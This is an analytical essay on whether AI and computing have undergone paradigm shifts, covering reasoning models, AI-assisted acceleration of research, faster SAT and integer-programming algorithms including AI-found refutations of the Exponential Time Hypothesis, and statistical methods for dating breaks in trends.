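| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining, but o3 scores 22 points higher in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gap came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

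These numbers allow a rough check on Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much pretraining compute as its predecessors and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. If every factor of ten is worth 10 points, o1's gain of 15.5 points equals about 35 times more pretraining, and o3's gain of 22 points about 160 times. This conversion rate rests on a single pair of models, and the index favours tasks that suit reasoning. Still, the tenfold estimate looks low for o1 and does not describe o3.

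### New method, compute, data or AI research

A new method is the best-supported cause of the 2024 acceleration, because OpenAI's models improved so much while their pretraining hardly changed. The method worked partly by using more computation. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* offers a less dramatic reading, in which developers began with very little reinforcement learning and quickly raised it towards the scale of pretraining. On this reading, once the two are about equal, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing, and progress ends up less than a year ahead of the old trend.

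METR's data can test that prediction. If task length had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's four minutes, the best model of February 2026 would have managed tasks of about two hours. Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours, which puts it 17 months ahead of the old trend. At the low end of the estimate's range, five hours, it is only 9 months ahead. The central estimate therefore implies a gain of more than a year, but the measurement is too noisy to rule out a gain of less than a year.

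The second acceleration is harder to explain because companies disclose little about how they train models. At Anthropic, increased computing power seems to explain only a small part of it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022, so these models are far more capable but used less than five times as much computation. McCandlish's figure covers only single training runs, and the experiments that precede them may use much more.

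METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AP reported that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new data, hiring or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI.

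Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80% figure, because the company redacted most of the evidence behind it. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redactions protected trade secrets and kept other companies from copying the method. The doubling also rests partly on unpublished models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate.

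Public experiments suggest that AI systems contribute less to AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models a version of the code and up to $10,000 each to speed it up. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two made it 1% and 1.5% faster, and that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%. But the code was already highly optimised, and the models were older than the ones Anthropic was using by October. OpenAI also attributes only a smaller part of its 2026 acceleration to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

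Better data could explain much of the fall in loss, as it did in the experiment with older training recipes and text collections. Neither company has published enough about its training text to show whether it does.

### A bend in the trend or a new paradigm

Faster progress is poor evidence of a new paradigm by itself. The acceleration in pretraining shows that a company can speed up sharply without a new basic method, by fixing its training problems and then applying two years of accumulated ideas. Faster research by AI would also speed up progress, and could do so while every model remained a transformer that learned by gradient descent.

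The case for calling reasoning models a paradigm shift rests on how they differ from earlier models. Alexander thought the change in task lengths around 2024 was too small to count against a smooth forecast, which is defensible as a judgement about forecasts. But a forecaster who followed only pretraining would have seen almost no progress at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models went from four-minute tasks to tasks of several hours. Yudkowsky predicted that a new way of using computation would make the old curve useless. This is close to what happened, except that the broader trend continued and even steepened.

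The strongest reason to call reasoning models a continuation of the earlier method is that they still depend on pretraining. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as a way to draw out abilities the base model already has, and says it pursued the method because GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning. Nobody has produced a comparable reasoning model without first pretraining it on a huge amount of text.

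### The four tests

Pretraining had stalled at OpenAI by 2024, and GPT-4.5 showed how expensive further progress was. The stall was temporary, since loss fell steeply in 2026. But models that answered immediately also had a limit that more pretraining could ease but not remove, because they spent no more computation on a hard question than on an easy one when the answers were the same length.

With reasoning models, developers began to reward right answers as well as accurate prediction, and users could buy more computation at answering time. Both ideas had precedents. AlphaGo had learned from the results of its own games and searched before every move, and researchers had prompted language models to write out their steps since 2022. Reasoning models were the first general models to learn to do this well across many subjects.

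Epoch AI's results show both a jump and faster growth, but the faster growth has lasted only about two years. Some of it may come from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, which can happen only once, and the progress of 2026 has other likely causes.

Ho and Berg estimate that ten times as much pretraining would have matched the first reasoning models. GPT-4 cost over $100 million, so this would have cost about $1 billion, which a leading company could have afforded. Matching o3 would have taken roughly 160 times as much pretraining, at a cost of about $16 billion, and the resulting model would have been much more expensive to run.

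## Faster algorithms for classical problems

Most programs that sort records, plan routes or draw up schedules don't use machine learning. Since 2000, algorithms for some of these classical problems have improved more than hardware has, while those for many others have hardly improved. In October 2026, AI systems disproved a central assumption about how far such algorithms can improve, but the algorithms they found are too slow to use on inputs of any practical size.

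### How running time grows

An algorithm's running time depends on the size of its input, usually written n. Suppose a shopkeeper has a list of n daily profits and losses and wants to find the run of consecutive days with the largest total. The obvious method adds up every possible run, which takes about n³/6 additions. For a million days, that is 1.7 × 10^17 additions, or more than five years at a billion a second. A computer 1,000 times faster would need almost two days.

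In 1977 the statistician Jay Kadane found a method that reads the list only once. For each day, it calculates the best total of any run ending that day, which is the day's own figure plus the previous day's best total if that total was positive. The largest of these totals is the answer. A million days take a few million steps, or a few thousandths of a second on the slower computer.

No fixed hardware gain can make up for this difference on long lists. If the old method runs on a computer G times faster, Kadane's method still finishes first once n²/6 is larger than G, assuming Kadane's method takes one step per day. For a computer a million times faster, that happens on lists of more than about 2,450 days. Faster hardware helps exponential algorithms even less. An algorithm that tries every setting of n on/off switches takes 2^n steps, so a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about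 ten more switches in the same time.

The algorithm with the worse growth rate may be faster on small inputs. For example, one that takes n² steps is faster than one that takes 1,000 × n steps when n is below 1,000.

### A survey of 113 algorithm families

Sherry and Thompson (*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, 2021) compared such gains with hardware improvements across 113 algorithm families, collected from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms that solve the same problem. The sorting family, for example, has 25 algorithms in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, which appears to be an earlier version of the survey. Sherry and Thompson measured hardware improvements using the processor test scores in Hennessy and Patterson's textbook.

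About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For inputs of a million items, 30% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware, and the share rose to 43% for inputs of a billion. Thompson told MIT News, in *How quickly do algorithms improve*, that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware at billions or trillions of data points.

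Individual problems differ widely from the averages. For inputs of a million items, Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings* show that algorithms for the shopkeeper's problem improved much faster than hardware, while those for building self-balancing trees, which keep data in order, did not. Some families had little room to improve. Merge sort, from 1945, needs about n × log₂ n comparisons to sort n items, and no method that sorts by comparing items can do much better.

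Most of the progress in the survey is also old. In the 1970s researchers improved about a third of the known algorithm families, and the rate fell in later decades. The survey shows that algorithms can matter as much as hardware, but it gives little support to the idea of a shift since 2000. It covers only exact algorithms and judges them by formulas for their running time, so it leaves out programs that became much faster in practice while their worst-case running time stayed the same.

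### Logic solvers that learn from contradictions

Solvers for the satisfiability problem, or SAT, are the best example of such programs. The problem is to decide whether a group of switches can be set to obey every rule in a list, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software. According to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, solvers often handle practical problems very efficiently, although some problems still take exponential time.

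Solvers of the 1960s guessed one switch at a time, worked out what followed from the rules, and reversed the latest guess when they reached a contradiction. Modern solvers add conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in a program called GRASP in 1996. Suppose a list includes these rules:

- If x and a are on, b is on.
- If a is on, c is on.
- b and c are not both on.

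The solver turns x on, guesses 20 unrelated switches, and then turns a on. The first two rules force b and c on, which breaks the third. The solver traces the contradiction back to x and a, and adds a rule that they cannot both be on. It then returns directly to its guess about x and turns a off. An older solver could run into the same contradiction again for each of the roughly one million settings of the 20 unrelated switches.

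In 2001 a group at Princeton University presented Chaff, a solver that was 10 to 100 times as fast as earlier ones on difficult problems. A solver spends most of its time finding rules that force a switch into one position. A rule cannot force anything while two of its options remain open, so Chaff tracked only two options in each rule and skipped the rule until one of them failed. When guessing, it also gave priority to switches that had appeared in recent contradictions.

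Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested old and new solvers in 2020 on computers built about twenty years apart. The best old solver finished fewer than half of the test problems on the new computer, while the best new solver finished about half on the old one. New solvers on the new computer finished nearly all of them. Better algorithms had therefore improved performance at least as much as better hardware had, and each had made the other more useful.

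### Integer programming

Integer programming finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from 2001 and 2020 and found that algorithms had become about 50 times as fast on average and hardware about 20 times as fast, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 times. Algorithm speed therefore doubled about every three and a half years, while hardware speed took more than four and a half years to double. For linear programming, which allows fractions, algorithms became only about nine times as fast.

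These averages understate the progress because new solvers can finish in seconds some problems that the old ones could not finish in any reasonable time. Progress may have been even faster in the 1990s. Robert Bixby, who developed a leading commercial solver, measured a gain of about 29,000-fold from software alone between 1991 and 2007. The two studies used different problems, so their rates are hard to compare. Much of the improvement Bixby measured was a one-time gain from implementing ideas that mathematicians had published years earlier.

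### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The theoretical limits of SAT seemed much firmer. In 3-SAT, each rule mentions at most three switches, and trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n steps. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), a page that tracks the record, lists the best algorithm known in August 2026 at about 1.307^n steps. For 100 switches, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps instead of 10^30.

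Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as stated in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. The 1.307^n record corresponds to c = 0.386. Refuting the hypothesis would require an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, a running time written as 2^o(n).

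On 16 October 2026, an OpenAI model found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The company checked the proof the next day in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but it still refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI published the result on 26 October, and Anthropic published a different algorithm, also found by its AI, the same day.

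Both algorithms count all the settings that satisfy the rules, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives both a running time of 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where O omits a constant factor. No one yet knows whether problems like 3-SAT have algorithms whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n, which is the P versus NP question.

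### Counting without trying every setting

If 100 switches were divided into two groups of 50, and no rule involved switches from both groups, a computer could count the valid settings of each group and multiply the results. That would take 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. In a hard problem, the rules connect the switches too thoroughly for this, so one of OpenAI's methods gradually changes the rules until the problem splits into independent parts.

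Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the method with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings are good. The rules share switch 2, so the second rule now reads a blend instead, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, with 1 for on and 0 for off. For each setting, the method multiplies the scores of the two rules, and then it adds up the products:

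1. With switch 3 on, the second rule always scores 1, and three settings of the other switches obey the first rule. They contribute 3.
2. With switch 3 off, the second rule scores 1 − T if switch 2 is on and 0 otherwise. Two settings have switch 2 on, so they contribute 2(1 − T).
3. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 0 the rules are the original ones, and the total is the correct count of 5.
4. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the problem splits. The first team has three good settings and the second has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.

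The total follows a straight line, so its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 give the total of 5 at T = 0. Larger problems give a curve of higher degree, which the algorithm reconstructs from several values of T where the problem nearly splits into separate teams. The remaining links between teams pass through short summaries, such as how many switches in a team are on, and the algorithm tries every combination of summary values. Smaller teams are quicker to count but need more summaries. OpenAI's proof balances these two effects so that each team is an ever smaller fraction of the switches as n grows.

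Anthropic's algorithm turns the count into a sum over a network of K points, each linked to all the others. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm rewrites this sum as many sums that are easier to compute, some added and some subtracted, merges groups of points, and repeats the process. Each round squares the number of points the algorithm can handle and, in the best version, divides the exponent by √2. Halving the exponent therefore takes two rounds and raises K to the fourth power. Starting from 1,000 points, the first halving needs 10^12 points and the second needs 10^48.

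### No gain at any practical size

Because this improvement is so slow, the hidden constant determines how large a problem must be before the bound helps. For problems with a limited number of rules per switch, OpenAI's bound is 2^(Cn/√ln n), where n is the number of switches. If C were 1, the bound would be lower than 1.307^n above about 800 switches. But Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof and found a C of about 600,000 for typical hard random problems. With that C, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when √ln n exceeds 600,000, which means n would have more than 500 billion binary digits.

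Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones. With several improvements he made, it outperforms them only above about 2^420 rules, assuming one rule per switch. That is roughly 10^126, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. For general 3-SAT, he estimates that the threshold is 2^8,600,000,000 switches.

The first version of an algorithm is often a poor guide to how useful it will become. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first algorithm for linear programming whose running time grows only as a power of the input size. It was too slow in practice, but five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a practical one. Matrix multiplication is a less encouraging precedent, because for decades the methods with the best growth rates have been too slow to use.

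Majdoddin's results suggest that 3-SAT will be more like matrix multiplication unless someone finds another idea. Using a simplified model of the computation they need, he proved that a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's cannot gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches, however much anyone improves the constants. OpenAI's method is outside that class, but even with improvements he thinks justified, it would not gain below about 2^370,000 switches. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

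### Hardness results that lost their support

Researchers had used ETH to show that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithm. Some of those conclusions are now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover, which asks for the fewest points in a network that touch every link, among the problems that now have 2^o(n) algorithms. The same argument does not obviously work for problems whose solution must form a connected network, because describing the connections takes about n log n switches, which cancels the saving. For these problems, the old limits may still be true but are now unproven.

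The refutation also disproved the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the best possible running time for SAT approaches 2^n as rules get longer. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT who had long doubted the hypothesis, describes it in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* as a claim that even 1.9999^n is impossible. The hypothesis was best known for implying that no algorithm can compare two long strings, such as DNA sequences, much faster than the standard method, whose running time grows as n². Researchers can still derive that limit from a related hypothesis about rules of unlimited length, and Brunner and colleagues say this second hypothesis remains open.

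Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Brunner and colleagues think most such results need only a small change. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which the exponent may be smaller than n but cannot fall to a fixed lower power such as n^0.99. For a million switches, n^0.99 is about 871,000, so large problems remain infeasible in the worst case under this weaker hypothesis. ETH also ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than √n for finding a round trip through every town on a map whose roads never cross, while the older hypothesis rules out only fixed lower powers such as n^0.49.

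The replacement hypothesis is unproved and less precise, because it is insensitive to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Brunner and colleagues already suggest weaker hypotheses in case it fails too. Their caution seems sensible, since *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts how new algorithms overturned both exponential-time hypotheses in one month.

### Everyday algorithms found by AI

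AI systems have also improved algorithms that people use every day, but by much smaller factors. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found sorting routines that were up to 70% faster for very short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results with automatic tests, and builds on the best versions.

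One of AlphaEvolve's programs for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This is valuable to Google, but the price-performance of chips currently improves by the same amount in about six days. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Larger matrices can be split repeatedly into smaller blocks and multiplied the same way, so the number of multiplications for n × n matrices grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. Even for matrices with a million rows, that saves less than a fifth of the multiplications.

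In 2025 NVIDIA researchers applied a similar approach to whole SAT solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started from solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition and produced versions that beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 contest. Improving a whole solver is a more substantial result than speeding up one routine, but the new solvers still relied on clause learning.

### The four tests

Worst-case algorithms for 3-SAT improved little between 1999 and 2026. The best one in 1999 took about 1.334^n steps for n variables, and the 2026 record was 1.307^n, which is only about seven times as fast for 100 variables. In the 1990s, practical solvers had a different limit because they repeated work after each contradiction. They were still improving when AI systems began to modify them.

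Clause learning changed how solvers work, but it predates 2000, and Chaff mainly made it faster. The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic are a clearer change of mechanism because they use algebra to calculate the number of solutions instead of searching for one.

The gain from a better growth rate increases with the size of the problem, so it speeds up progress over time only if users move to larger problems, as they often do when computers improve. Integer programming instead improved through many separate changes, at an average of about 22% a year. That was faster than single processors improved after 2003, but it continued an existing trend.

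At their 2001 rate of improvement, processors would have matched Chaff's speedup in 5 to 11 years, but at the rate since 2015 they would take 27 to 53. For 3-SAT, the old methods need no extra resources, because they are still faster than the new ones on every problem small enough to store.

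## How a shift is identified and dated

Most shifts in computing have several possible starting dates. Clause learning for logic solvers began in 1996 if a shift starts with an invention, or in 2001 if it starts with the first program that made the idea clearly worth using. For deep learning, the possible dates are as much as 25 years apart. The choice of date affects forecasts, because estimates of when the next shift will come often start from the date of the last one.

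### Four ways to date a shift

The date of invention is the year when someone first published or built the new method. Many inventions lead nowhere, so nobody can recognise a shift at that point. A convincing demonstration comes when the method clearly beats older ones on a task that people already cared about. Wide adoption comes when most people who do the work have switched, which can take years because they have to learn new skills and replace equipment. The last option is to date the shift to the year when some measured quantity, such as the cost of computation, starts to grow or fall at a different rate.

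The dates disagree because they mark different events, often among different people. A few leading laboratories can change the trend in the largest training runs long before most researchers change their methods. Whether a break appears also depends on what is measured. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that AI patents and publications have grown at a roughly constant rate over long periods, doubling every ten years, so a count of papers shows little sign of a shift.

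### A break test, step by step

If a quantity grows by a fixed percentage each year, its logarithm plots as a straight line over time, and the line bends when the growth rate changes. Suppose the base-2 logarithms of a measure over nine years are 0.1, 0.4, 1.1, 1.4, 2.1, 2.9, 4.1, 4.9 and 6.1.

1. Fit one straight line. The best one rises by 0.75 a year, a doubling time of 16 months. Its squared errors add up to 1.15.
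2. Fit two lines that meet in the fifth year. The first rises by about 0.5 a year and the second by about 1, so the doubling time falls from two years to one. The squared errors add up to 0.087.
3. Ask whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters, since a bent line can never fit worse than a straight one. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, multiplies the number of points by the logarithm of the ratio of the errors, which gives 9 × ln(1.15/0.087) = 23.2. This has to exceed ln 9 = 2.2 for each extra parameter. The second slope and the year of the bend make two, or 4.4 in total, so the break is justified.

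If the second line had reduced the errors only to 0.77, the last step would have given 3.6, and the rule would have favoured the single line.

Researchers are much more likely to find a false break in a trend if they choose which year to test after seeing the data. Suppose a trend has no real break, and a test of any one year has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. Ten independent tests would find at least one false break about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Tests of neighbouring years share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The same problem arises when a researcher tests only the year where the graph seems to bend, because picking that year by eye is in effect testing them all.

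In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated stricter thresholds for tests that search the data for the date of a break. For a change in one coefficient, the test statistic has to exceed about 8.7 instead of 3.8 if the break may fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the data. Researchers can also fix the year in advance, or check whether a trend line with a bend predicts later data better than a straight one, as Epoch AI did in its test for faster progress since 2024.

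### The cost of computation since 1850

Nordhaus fitted a trend line to the cost of computation on 235 devices, from manual arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006, and allowed the rate of decline to change every ten years from 1945. The halving times below are calculated from his rates.

| Period | Time for the cost to halve | New device in his sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | over 100 years | Relays, 1939; vacuum tubes, 1942 |
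| 1945–1955 | 18 months | – |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months | Transistors, 1956 |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months | Microprocessors, 1971 |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months | – |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months | – |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months | – |

He also used a Chow test, which checks whether the same line fits the data before and after a given year. The most likely year for the main break was 1944, though the data could not clearly rule out neighbouring years.

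The decline in computing costs first accelerated three years before the invention of the transistor, and its rate hardly changed when transistor computers entered the sample. The decline accelerated again from 1985 without a new device, since microprocessors were already 14 years old. A test for breaks in the cost trend would therefore miss the move to transistors, the standard example of a paradigm shift, and would identify a shift in 1985 that no new switching device explains.

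Both accelerations also fall close to dates at which Nordhaus's measure of performance changes. He used mainly addition times for the period up to about 1944, then instructions per second, and increasingly standard test programs from 1984. As a check, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a modern PC. By this measure, the PC was 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion on Nordhaus's index. The index gets the total about right, but the check does not show whether the index places the gains in the right decades.

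This uncertainty matters little for the 1944 break, which is more certain than the 1985 one. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, but over forty years that amounts to less than 3% a year, too small an error to turn a halving time of 18 months into one of over a century.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this approach to 2022. They fixed the possible breaks in advance at 2005, because Dennard scaling had ended around 2004, and at 2015, to space the periods about evenly. They concluded that the fall in the cost of computation had slowed only since the mid-2010s. Performance on single tasks grew more slowly after 2005, when clock speeds had stopped rising, but the amount of work a processor could do in a given time grew at about its old rate until 2015. The date of the slowdown therefore differs by ten years depending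 on which measure of performance they used. Fixing the years in advance kept them from searching the data for a break, but the real changes could have come a few years earlier or later.

### Eras of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems and divided their history into three eras.

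| Era | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022, models of ordinary size | 72 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months |
| Large-scale models, from September 2015 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months |

The change around 2010 is large enough that it doesn't depend on the exact year. Starting the deep learning era in 2012 instead makes the earlier doubling time 19.6 months and barely changes the later one. The data therefore cannot establish which year is right, and the team chose 2010 on historical grounds. By then, researchers were already training large models on GPUs, and Cireșan's digit network and a language network by Tomáš Mikolov had beaten older methods. Speech-recognition researchers also came to favour deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its contest.

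The evidence for a separate large-scale era is weaker. The team picked out the unusually large models by eye, beginning with AlphaGo, and then chose a statistical cut-off to match their selection. They were not confident in the distinction.

In 2024 Epoch AI ran a formal break test with three times as many estimates. For notable models since 2010, no alternative fit reliably better than a single line, with training compute growing 4.1 times a year. For models that were among the ten largest at their release, a bent line fit better in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. But the bend was a slowdown around 2018, a year after the transformer appeared. The result is sensitive to two game-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Growth after the bend is 3.3 times a year with them and 4.2 times without them.

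Training compute is also an input, so a break in its growth trend shows when developers became willing to spend more on computation. This is only indirect evidence of a better method.

### Jumps instead of bends

A trend can also jump ahead and then continue at its old rate. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed such jumps in 38 technological trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020).

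The survey measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year and stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least 10 years, large if it is at least 100, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

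AI Impacts found 88 substantial jumps in 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of them were large. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, ten of which caused a jump that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for example, released as much energy per unit of weight as explosives would have reached after about 7,000 more years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* lists five more events with robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years. The researchers mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the results give at best an upper limit on how common jumps are.

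Neither of the survey's AI trends, image recognition and chess, had a jump of ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's jump at three to six years, depending on how progress is measured. The lowest figure can be reconstructed from the best error rate in the ImageNet contest, which fell 2.4 percentage points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. The next year, AlexNet reduced it by a further 9.4 points, to 16.4%, without extra training data. At the earlier rate, that reduction would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so the jump is about three years.

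Even a perfect program would not have qualified by this measure. A fall from 25.8% to zero in one year would have been 10.75 years of progress at the earlier rate, a jump of 9.75 years. That rate is also very uncertain, because it comes from only two contests.

The criteria are hard to meet in any fast-growing field. If performance doubles every two years, a jump equal to ten years of progress requires a 32-fold gain, and a jump equal to a hundred years requires a gain of about 10^15. The survey can show that deep learning did not produce a jump as large as the one from nuclear weapons without ruling out a change in method.

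### Deep learning and the transformer by each method

| Way of dating | Deep learning | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1989, LeCun's convolutional networks | 2017 |
| Convincing demonstration | 2010, Cireșan's digits, or 2012, AlexNet | 2017 for translation, 2018 for general language tests |
| Wide adoption | About 2014, when nearly all ImageNet contestants used it | About 2020 among language researchers, 2022 among the public |
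| Break in a trend | About 2010, in training compute | 2016 to 2018, in the size of language models |
| Spread | 25 years | 6 years |

The spread for deep learning depends largely on which date is used for its invention. It is eight years if deep learning began with layer-by-layer pretraining in 2006, and 47 if it began with the first multi-layer networks in 1967. The transformer has a clearer starting point because one paper introduced the whole design. Its first broad success in language tests was BERT, a model that Google released in 2018.

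A break test can show that a trend changed without showing which invention was responsible, so the break attributed to the transformer may have another cause. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the number of parameters in language models began to double every four to eight months at some point between 2016 and 2018. But in January 2017, five months before the transformer, Google researchers published an LSTM-based mixture-of-experts model with up to 137 billion parameters.

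### Published lists of eras

Lists of AI's eras differ even more, because each writer counts a different kind of change. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected another age of research from 2026, with each date uncertain by a few years.

| List | What it classifies | Changes since 2000 |
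|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | How computation becomes results | One, the move to large-scale training by gradient descent |
| Alexander | Landmark discoveries | Four, in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024 |
| Sutskever | What drives progress | Three, in 2012, 2020 and 2026 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Growth in training compute | Two, in 2010 and late 2015 |

All four accounts include the rise of deep learning, and the three that date it put it between 2010 and 2012. They disagree about the transformer. Alexander lists it as a landmark, but it falls in the middle of Sutskever's first age of research and inside Yudkowsky's current paradigm. Sutskever puts his boundary at 2020, when developers began to scale up the transformer, which was then three years old.

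Sutskever also predicted that making models another 100 times larger would help but would not transform what they can do. Progress in 2026 only partly supports his division into ages, because OpenAI credits the steep fall in its pretraining loss to both long-term research and more computing power.

### Alexander's estimate from Lindy's law

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses these dates to forecast the next shift. It relies on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander's median estimate for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, his median estimate is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

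The numbers follow from one assumption. Let a be the time since the last shift, and suppose that today is equally likely to fall at any point between that shift and the next. The fraction of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next shift comes within x years if this fraction is at least a/(a + x), so

P(next shift within x years) = 1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

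The probability is one half when x = a and one quarter when x = a/3. For a = 9, it is one half at nine years and one quarter at three years. For a = 16, it is one half at sixteen years and one quarter at a little over five years.

The formula also leaves a 10% chance that the next shift takes more than 81 years. If shifts instead had the same chance of arriving every year, with the same nine-year median, there would be a 10% chance that the next one takes more than 30 years. But there would be a 25% chance that it arrives within 3.7 years, so Alexander's estimate for the near future does not depend much on the shape of Lindy's law.

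The estimate depends more on using only the latest interval. In the 16 years after 2010, Alexander's list has one advance at least as important as the transformer, which is the transformer itself. A constant rate of one in 16 years gives a 17% chance of another within three years (1 − e^(−3/16)). Counting from 1967 gives two such advances in 59 years, which lowers the chance to 10%.

Alexander would probably object that the number of AI researchers has grown enormously since then. He thinks growth in a field usually offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and that AI systems will soon speed up the search, so he treats the Lindy figures as an upper limit on the wait. This is a reasonable argument for a probability above 10%, but it relies on a judgement about research that is not part of the formula.

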